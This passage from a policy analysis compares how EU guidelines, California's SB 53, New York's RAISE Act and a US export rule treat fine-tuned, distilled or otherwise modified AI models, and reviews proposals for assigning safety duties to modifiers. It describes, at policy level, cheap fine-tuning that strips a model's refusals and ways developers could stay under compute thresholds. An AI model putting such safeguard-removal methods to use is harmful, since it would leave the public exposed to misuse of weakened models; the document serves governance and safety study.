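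A frontier developer must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Unlike the European Commission, California sets no numerical threshold for when a change is substantial. It leaves that judgement to the company, and a large developer must explain in its own plan how it decides.

In SB 53's findings, the legislature gives "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim. It also acknowledges that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. But the law instructs it to keep them focused on the frontier and on well-resourced developers, so the review is more likely to raise the threshold than to extend the law to companies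 behind the frontier.

### New York's lost clause on distillation

An earlier New York State Senate text of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further than California by covering any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", regardless of the compute used to train it. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, the clause applied only if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

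That condition would have removed most of the clause's effect. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for training with 10^26 operations. At that price, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, and training DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model would have cost about $2,500. The clause would not have covered DeepSeek's student models anyway, because their parent, R1, was itself far below 10^26 operations. But a company could have distilled a frontier model above that threshold just as cheaply.

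Governor Hochul signed the New York act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, because she thought it too broad and vague. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, repeals the earlier article, including the distillation clause, and replaces it with text that does not mention distillation. The bill copies California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word. The amended law applies from 1 January 2027.

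New York also adopted California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that this replaced a compute-based definition of large developers. The change excludes companies that spent heavily on training but earned little.

New York's law is stricter in other respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they operate a frontier model in the state. These differences do not extend the law to more modifiers, and the uncertainty about whose compute counts is the same in both states. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and can recommend changes to it in annual reports from 2028.

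### A percentage test in federal export rules

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a short-lived rule that combined a fixed amount with a percentage. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that this total included later fine-tuning.

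The rule did not restrict published weights or, generally, models derived from them. According to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025), a derived model became restricted if a company's additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The percentage therefore did not depend on which model the company had modified.

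Another part of the rule did measure fine-tuning against the original model. It barred approved foreign data centres from training controlled models in many countries, but allowed fine-tuning of up to "25 percent of the training operations of the original AI model", according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The European approach is similar, and the Commission published its own fraction six months later. However, the American rule was meant to keep valuable weights out of rival countries, and it did not require anyone to test the effects of fine-tuning.

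On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) gives the dates). The formal repeal took longer, and in March 2026 the Bureau withdrew a draft meant to rescind parts of the rule, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

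### Ways around a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos looked at four ways a developer could improve a model while staying below a compute threshold. They wrote before SB 53 existed, but the law can be tested against their list.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment under SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Detectable general improvement after about 14% more compute | Counts towards the model's total |
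| Distillation and similar reuse of trained models | Up to about 10 times less compute for similar abilities | No rule for counting the parent's training |
| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | Saves 20 to 76% of compute | Original and added training apparently both count |
| Using more compute to answer each request | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 100 times more training | Does not count |

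The figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's average prediction error to its training compute. In the version they used, the error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Measurements of the error are noisy, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that an improvement has to be about 2 percent to stand out. The necessary increase in compute is then

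(1 / 0.98)^(1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15. They would add successive rounds of fine-tuning together, which the EU's guidelines leave unclear.

This basis for a fraction is better documented than the one the Commission has given for its one-third threshold. But it measures the smallest general improvement a researcher could detect, which is not the same as a dangerous improvement. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some methods have greatly improved results on particular tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

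The main worry about fine-tuning was that a developer could keep its model below the threshold and then train it further instead of starting again. SB 53 prevents this, because the same company used the compute for both rounds of training. On the narrower reading of the law, a company that starts from someone else's model could still avoid the threshold this way.

A related way to avoid regulation is to train a powerful parent model, never release it, and sell only a student model distilled from it. SB 53 partly addresses this too. A company that trains a frontier model counts as a frontier developer even if it never releases the model, and large frontier developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. But the law would still not cover the student if its own training used fewer than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating a student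 whenever its parent is above the threshold, as New York's first text did.

The last technique, letting a model make hundreds of attempts at a problem, doesn't change the weights, so a rule for modifiers would not cover it. The cost of each answer limits how widely a company can offer this, though it may not deter someone who needs only one good answer. Pistillo and Villalobos also caution that the estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes.

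### The same modification under each rule

Suppose a firm spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP modifying an open-weight model that was trained with 5 × 10^25. This adds 80 percent to the model's training compute, for a total of 9 × 10^25. The table compares this firm with one that adds the same amount to a model trained with four times as much compute, and assumes that neither firm has any other frontier model.

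| Rule | Base of 5 × 10^25 (80% added) | Base of 2 × 10^26 (20% added) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines | Provider of a systemic-risk model, with safety duties | Ordinarily not a provider |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No duties, because the base is not a covered model | Developer of a covered model, with full duties |
| SB 53 | No duties, because the total is below 10^26 | Probably no duties, because the firm used less than 10^26 itself |
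| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Export rule (not enforced) | No licence needed, because the total is below 10^26 | No licence needed, because the addition is below 25% of the base |

In the first case, only the EU imposes duties on the firm. SB 1047 would not have applied even though the firm passed 3 × 10^25 operations, because that threshold applied only to modifications of covered models. Pistillo and Villalobos identified this gap while other states could still use the bill's text as a template. The December 2025 version of the RAISE Act might have applied to the firm if it had distilled a larger frontier model into the base model, since 4 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $40 million.

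In the second case, the results for the EU and SB 1047 are reversed. The firm has spent the same amount modifying a much more capable base model, and the EU's guidelines ordinarily do not treat the change as significant.

### What each kind of line misses

The EU's threshold for modifications is one-third of the base model's training compute, while SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two are equal for a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and SB 1047's is stricter for larger ones. Since SB 1047 covered only base models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, its threshold would have been stricter wherever it applied. For a base model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the EU's threshold is about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 11 times SB 1047's.

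A fixed compute threshold misses companies that start with a smaller model and transform it, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5. SB 1047 would not have covered Composer 2.5 because its base model was far too small. Its estimated total training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is also well below the threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The Chinese open-weight models fall well short of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. If Moonshot used 30 trillion, a modifier would become a provider in the EU after adding about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The modifier would have to add about 8 × 10^25 FLOP to turn K3 into a frontier model in California, and even then the modifier would probably not be a frontier developer.

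The fractional threshold can also cover more companies than a safety rule needs to. In the EU, a firm becomes a provider if it adds 10^23 FLOP to an ordinary model trained with less than three times that amount. That much compute costs perhaps $100,000 at the price Pistillo and Villalobos cite. The firm's duties are light, but it would have none under a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold is also easier to apply if it counts only the modifier's own compute, because the modifier can find that figure in its own records.

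Legislators could use both tests. The export rule did, but a company had to exceed the higher figure, which favoured modifiers. A rule that used the lower of SB 1047's fixed amount and the EU's fraction would cover the firm in both cases above, as long as it did not also require the base model to exceed 10^26. It would still not cover a fine-tune that removes a model's refusals for less than a dollar. Of the American texts, only SB 1047 addressed this problem, by requiring the original developer to plan for it before release.

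## Proposals for who should answer for a modified model

The laboratory that built a model can be identified and found, but someone who strips its safeguards for less than a dollar may be anonymous and impossible to find. Williams and colleagues weigh three ways of assigning responsibility. Lawmakers could put duties on modifiers, require original developers to prepare for modification, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. Lawmakers could also combine these approaches.

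The paper recommends that governments first issue guidance. When they impose safety duties on original developers, those duties should cover the changes others might make. Governments should impose duties on modifiers only if modified models keep causing harm despite the first two steps. Original developers come before modifiers in this order because they are few and generally well funded, and many already do some of the work. Hacker and Holweg add the law-and-economics argument that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and that one developer can act at the source for less than a thousand companies would spend acting separately.

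Guidance needs no legislation. It would advise modifiers to choose base models that come with documentation and a channel for reporting incidents, and to assess any change they suspect has raised the risk. Courts might also consult it when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care. But a person who wants an unsafe model will ignore it. Liability law can deal with dangers that no rule-maker anticipated, but only after someone has been harmed, and the victim may struggle to prove which company caused the harm.

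The weakness of this order is that the last step depends on evidence of harm, which may be hard to get. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models. They suspect this is partly because causation is hard to prove and partly because journalists rarely look into the underlying model. Modified models could therefore do damage for a long time before a regulator had proof, and with biological weapons the first proof might be a catastrophe.

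### Preparing a model for modification before release

An original developer can test how dangerous its model could become if others modify it, and leave a margin for that in its risk assessment. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, it can vet customers, monitor what they train on and cut off their access. Williams and colleagues also suggest that a developer could block fine-tuning that uses more than, for example, 10 percent of the original training compute, or run extra checks before allowing it.

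Suppliers of chemicals and food already have duties of this kind. EU rules on ingredients for explosives require sellers to verify that buyers have a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. In the US, makers of food additives must give food producers directions for staying within safe limits. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and who received it. A similar rule for AI would make modifiers record which model they started from and what they changed. Under such a rule, Cursor would have had to record its use of Kimi K2.5 from the start.

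The comparison with chemical suppliers works less well for published weights, because a supplier deals with each buyer, while a laboratory that posts its weights online may never know who downloads them. Williams and colleagues concede that many of their measures would be impractical for open models.

The EU already asks the largest developers to prepare for modification. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for providers of systemic-risk models. Anderljung, one of the three authors of the paper on modifiers, was a vice-chair of an expert group that worked on it. Companies that sign the Code commit to the following:

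| When | What the provider does |
| --- | --- |
| Before release | Leaves a safety margin for later gains in capability and for safeguards that others circumvent or disable |
| Before release | Makes safeguards robust enough against attacks such as hostile fine-tuning, given how it plans to distribute the model |
| Before release | Tells the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions its case for the model's safety would stop holding |
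| After release | Monitors use, for example by watching software repositories and recording breaches of its use restrictions |
| After release | Tells modifiers how to report serious incidents |
| After release | Updates its safety report if the model's capabilities or uses change materially |

The Code also requires providers to try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), their effort must match what people likely to misuse the model could do, and fine-tuning is one of the listed methods.

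Together, these commitments come close to what SB 1047 would have required in California. Refusal training alone would not be enough for a developer that wants to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model. The developer would have to show that the model is acceptable without refusals, keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or withhold the weights. The Code lists delaying the release of weights among its examples of safety measures. But it doesn't specify how large an attack the safeguards must survive, so two honest companies could set very different standards.

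CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter may indicate the norms that leading developers worldwide will be expected to follow. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories, so some of the most important publishers of open weights made none of these commitments.

Even where a provider signs the Code, the most useful information may not reach modifiers. A firm about to fine-tune a model needs to know which changes would invalidate the original safety case. The provider must give the AI Office these conditions, but the public gets at most a summary. The Code's introduction encourages providers to cooperate with modifiers and mentions information-sharing agreements, but does not require them. Publishing the conditions, without details that would help an attacker, would have few drawbacks.

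The Code's cybersecurity commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than some open-weight model, which matters for companies behind the frontier. This is presumably because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free to download. Each stronger open-weight release therefore exempts more closed models. The Code does not specify how to treat a model that is weaker overall but better at a particular task, such as hacking.

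### What original developers cannot foresee or undo

Original developers can assess the risk of someone removing a model's safeguards by attacking the model themselves before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model is tolerable without its refusals, it matters little which fine-tune removes them. The usual objection to putting the duty on original developers is that nobody can predict every use of a published model, but they don't need to do so for safeguards.

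Added capabilities are harder to plan for. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others on improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. A safety margin wide enough to cover a gain equivalent to twenty times the training compute would push many ordinary models past the threshold.

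Some improvements also depend on models that don't exist yet when the original is released. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so it could not have tested the effect of training Qwen2.5 on R1's answers. Likewise, no developer that publishes weights today can test the effect of training its model on the answers of next year's models.

The other difficulty is recalling a model once its weights are public. The Code lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a provider may have to take, but with open weights the provider can remove only its own copy. This makes the decision to publish more important and is a good reason for adversarial testing and staged release, but those precautions don't help with a danger that appears a year later. Only the people changing or distributing the model can act at that point, so duties on original developers are not enough. Williams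 and colleagues accept this and expect that some modifiers may eventually need duties of their own.

### Licence limits and open-source status

One measure in the paper is a licence that forbids dangerous modifications, such as fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards. Such a licence seems to conflict with the AI Act's open-source exemption, which requires a licence that lets anyone modify the model.

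The open-source exemption never applies to systemic-risk models, so their providers face no legal conflict if they tighten a licence to reduce risk, as the Code mentions. They may lose the right to call the model open source in the traditional sense, and may lose some users as a result.

The conflict affects ordinary models. A narrow ban on removing protections against weapons development would probably count as a safety term the Commission accepts. A general cap on added compute probably would not, because it would restrict hospitals as much as terrorists. Losing the exemption would bring extra paperwork, which a company could manage but which might lead a group of volunteers to stop publishing.

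No rule currently requires the developer of an ordinary model to restrict modification, so the developer can avoid the problem by not restricting it. The problem would become pressing if lawmakers extended duties to followers that publish open weights. They could then provide that licence terms required for safety do not affect the exemption. It would probably be better to ask for testing and clear warnings and leave the licence alone, because a licence restrains mainly people who intend to obey it. A licence does, however, give the developer grounds to ask a hosting site to remove an uncensored copy.

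### Choosing which modifiers to cover

Williams and colleagues would ideally regulate a modifier only if its change has raised a risk to an unacceptable level, or probably has, and if a duty on that modifier would meaningfully reduce the risk. A regulator needs something more concrete to go by. A good criterion tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and does not cover too many people. They examined more than a dozen candidates, and all of them have drawbacks:

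| Criterion | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the modifier | Easy to measure; picks out those with resources | Says little about risk |
| Control over the weights | Picks out those best able to fix a problem | Misses fine-tuning through an online service; may seem unfair to open models |
| Compute used | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; a company can stop just below the line |
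| Type of training data | Aims at risky subjects such as weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary biology or chemistry |
| Change to safeguards | A fairly good sign of some risks | Does not show how far the change went |
| Gain in capability | A good sign of some risks | Requires testing, and only after the modification |

They therefore combine several criteria in a test with three questions:

1. Do the safety rules already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
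2. Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way? If so, it is covered. Regulators could make an exception if the original developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.
3. Does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have made the risk unacceptable? Examples are a warning from the original developer, a large gain on tasks that matter in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

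They suggest starting the compute figure at about 10 percent of the threshold that brings original models under the rules. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's criterion is one-third of the base model's training compute, so for a base model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, it would be 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher.

A modifier covered by the test would register with the authorities, then show either that its change had not raised the risk too far or that it had dealt with the increase, for instance by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. If the original developer had written a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a given use), the modifier could build on it by showing that the argument still held after the change.

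In aviation, a company that fits new winglets to a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the new part and its effect on the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign may need an entirely new certificate. In medicine, the maker of a generic drug must show that it matches the original in properties such as active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In Europe, companies can make minor changes to a licensed drug by notifying regulators, but they need approval before making major ones.

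The aircraft and drug precedents both support testing the modified product as a whole and setting stricter requirements for bigger changes. But they depend on regulators having already approved the original product, which gives the modifier an official baseline. The EU does not approve general-purpose AI models before release, so their modifiers have no such baseline. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether two models are equally safe.

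The second question in the test gives firms a reason not to check their models. Suppose the Dutch firm's medical fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals and the firm never checks. The question doesn't cover the firm because it has not altered the refusals knowingly, but it would cover a firm that found this through testing and released the model anyway. Requiring a short test before and after fine-tuning would remove this incentive.

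The first question matters more for followers. If only systemic-risk models carry safety duties, the test doesn't cover a modifier that starts from an ordinary model, however much it adds. Kimi K2.5 was probably below the EU threshold, so Cursor would have had no duties as a modifier. A regulator could still treat Cursor as the developer of a new model because of Composer's total compute, but it could not apply that reasoning to DeepSeek's student models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a less advanced model could become unacceptably risky after enough improvement. They left such models out so that the rules for modifiers would reinforce the existing regime without widening it.

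### Adding a review of consequences to the compute threshold

Hacker and Holweg would cover more modifiers. They considered treating every fine-tune as significant until tests proved otherwise, which fits the Act's risk-based approach but would overwhelm small companies. They also considered exempting all small fine-tunes, which is simple but ignores evidence that a little training can make a model behave badly. Their compromise keeps the one-third threshold and adds a review of the modification's consequences. They were responding to the April 2025 draft and approved of its condition on combined compute, which the Commission later dropped.

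The test runs as follows:

1. The modifier compares its added compute with a third of the original. If it has used more, it counts as a provider unless it can produce extensive evidence that the change is not significant.
2. If it has used less, it considers who could be harmed and how. The method comes from engineering, where teams rank possible failures by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are.
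3. If the review finds a major new risk, or a large increase in an existing one, the modifier becomes a provider despite the low compute. A change that reduces the risks most relevant to the model's purpose and worsens only one other does not count.
4. The type of risk determines the duties. A systemic risk brings the safety duties in Article 55, while other risks bring only documentation and copyright duties.

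Suppose someone trains an open-weight systemic-risk model on 100 examples of obeying harmful requests. The training uses negligible compute, so the first step does not apply. The review finds that the model will now help with weapons, which is a severe harm and the likely result of the training. Hacker and Holweg would presume the change is significant, and the modifier would have to assess and reduce systemic risks. A person who did this on purpose will not review the model honestly, but the test would still give the AI Office a legal basis for acting against whoever published the model.

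The test is harder to apply to accidental changes, because even harmless instruction data weakened models' refusals in the experiments described earlier. Hacker and Holweg say well-chosen industrial data generally raises no major concern, and a reviewer would probably say the same of the Dutch firm's medical notes. A reviewer who looked only at the data would miss any weakened refusals, so the review needs to include at least a brief test of the finished model.

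A company might make a harmless modification that uses a lot of compute, such as adding 3 trillion tokens of public text in the EU's languages to a model originally trained on 7.1 trillion. That is about 42 percent of the original compute, so the company would be presumed to be a provider. It could try to rebut the presumption by testing both versions and showing that no risk had risen. But if the result was still an ordinary model, the evidence might cost more than the documentation it avoided. A successful rebuttal would also free the company from publishing a summary of the added training text, even though copyright holders want that summary whether or not the model is dangerous.

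Hacker and Holweg's test uses risk to assign duties that mostly concern information and copyright, so those duties may not address the risk. In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. The company becomes a provider under the test, but the documentation and copyright duties would not require it to stop the accusations.

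Their proposal for changing the law deals with this better. A modifier that makes a substantial change would have to evaluate the risks before release, in proportion to the change. One that makes a minor change would only have to review the consequences and keep a record. This would give some modifiers of ordinary models a safety duty for the first time. Oddly, a company that built the same model from scratch would have no such duty.

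The table shows the tests' results for five cases, assuming that Williams and colleagues' first question refers to systemic-risk models and using Hacker and Holweg's reading of the current Act.

| Modification | Commission's guidelines | Hacker and Holweg | Williams and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing safeguards from a systemic-risk model | Ordinarily no duties | Safety duties | Register and show that the risk is acceptable |
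| Removing safeguards from an ordinary model | Ordinarily no duties | Usually documentation and copyright | Not covered |
| Large, harmless training of an ordinary model | Documentation and copyright | The same, unless rebutted | Not covered |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Safety duties | Safety duties | Not covered as a modification |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 32B | Ordinarily no duties | Documentation and copyright, as a new model | Not covered |

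The last row reflects Hacker and Holweg's view that distillation generally produces a new model. They would also presume, unless there is evidence against it, that a student model has its parent's capabilities if the parent is above a compute threshold. R1 was below the systemic-risk threshold, so its students would not have gained safety duties under this presumption, but students of a leading model would.

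Hacker and Holweg also want a model to stay in the systemic-risk class after newer ones overtake it. They argue that GPT-4 did not become safer when GPT-4o appeared, and that developers may even maintain an old model less carefully. They propose measuring "most advanced" against the models of August 2024, when the Act took effect, or against a standard that changes only slowly. Either approach would bring many models that trail the most advanced ones into the class. The proposal is hard to square with the wording of the definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones, but it fits the Act's fixed compute threshold better than the Commission's moving standard does.

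### Changes outside the weights

The review of consequences can also apply to changes that involve no training, such as adding a new system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or a tool that searches documents. Hacker and Holweg would usually leave these changes to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems, except when the danger is extreme, as with a search tool connected to a nuclear oversight agency's files.

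The definitions that Sun and colleagues proposed in March 2026 support the opposite conclusion. Under them, a model consists only of its trained parameters and architecture, so adding a prompt or a search tool changes the system around the model and should not trigger the duties of model providers. This gives companies a clearer boundary, but it leaves the nuclear example to the rules for systems. Those rules would probably cover it, since Hacker and Holweg expect such cases to count as high-risk anyway.

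### Joint testing and a store of original models

Hacker and Holweg want the original developer and the modifier to share the testing. The developer would run standard tests on the base model and publish the results. The modifier would repeat them on its own version and add tests for the intended use. If a chatbot that assesses car insurance applicants discriminates against some of them, comparing the two sets of results would show whether the fault arose in the base model or in the modification.

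This works only if somebody has kept the original model. Developers of closed models replace them often, so Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where providers could deposit unmodified versions. To encourage deposits, they would have courts presume that the base model was at fault if no reference copy existed, unless its developer showed otherwise. The developer could do so through documentation or by letting a neutral third party examine the model in confidence. The presumption would need new legislation. They also propose a voluntary register of the main features of modified models.

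The repository would tempt thieves because it would hold the weights of valuable closed models in one place. Letting developers keep their own sealed copies, available to a court on request, would provide most of the benefit with less risk of theft.

Hacker and Holweg propose lighter duties for small firms that adapt existing models. These firms would review the consequences, follow a recognised code of conduct and fill in template documents. Their liability would stay the same, because a company's small size does not reduce the harm to an injured person.

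### Supervising thousands of modifiers

Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023, and Hugging Face now hosts about three million models, too many for any regulator to examine. Williams and colleagues warn that small firms might leave the market or ignore the rules, and that there may be too few experts to write and check so many safety cases.

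This is a strong argument against requiring every modifier to prepare a full safety case, but a weaker one against a duty that most could meet by running a standard test and keeping the result. Regulators in other fields rarely inspect every business. They rely on complaints, spot checks and investigations after accidents. A register limited to risky modifications, as in the three-question test, would also be far shorter than a list of everyone who has fine-tuned a model.

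Hacker and Holweg would give sites that host models duties like those of social media platforms, such as providing a way to report dangerous models and acting on the reports. A site like Hugging Face can remove an uncensored model much faster than the AI Office can identify the person who uploaded it. Copies will survive elsewhere, but fewer people will find them.

### Predictability

A company can calculate its share of compute before it starts training, but a review of consequences depends on judgement. Two lawyers might disagree about whether a risk is "major", and a cautious firm might give up a useful project. Hacker and Holweg generally regard reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as a substantial modification, which could alarm small companies because many firms now use such methods routinely.

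The one-third criterion is less predictable than it looks because it is unclear how to count compute and how much weight to give the word "indicative".

A regulator could make a risk-based test more certain by publishing a fixed set of safety questions and the largest permitted drop in score. A firm whose modified model stayed within the limit would be presumed to have made no significant change to the safeguards. Companies could train their models to pass these questions, so the AI Office would need to keep some questions secret and change them regularly. The Dutch firm could run such a check in an afternoon, and the result would give it evidence about its model's safeguards that a FLOP count does not provide.
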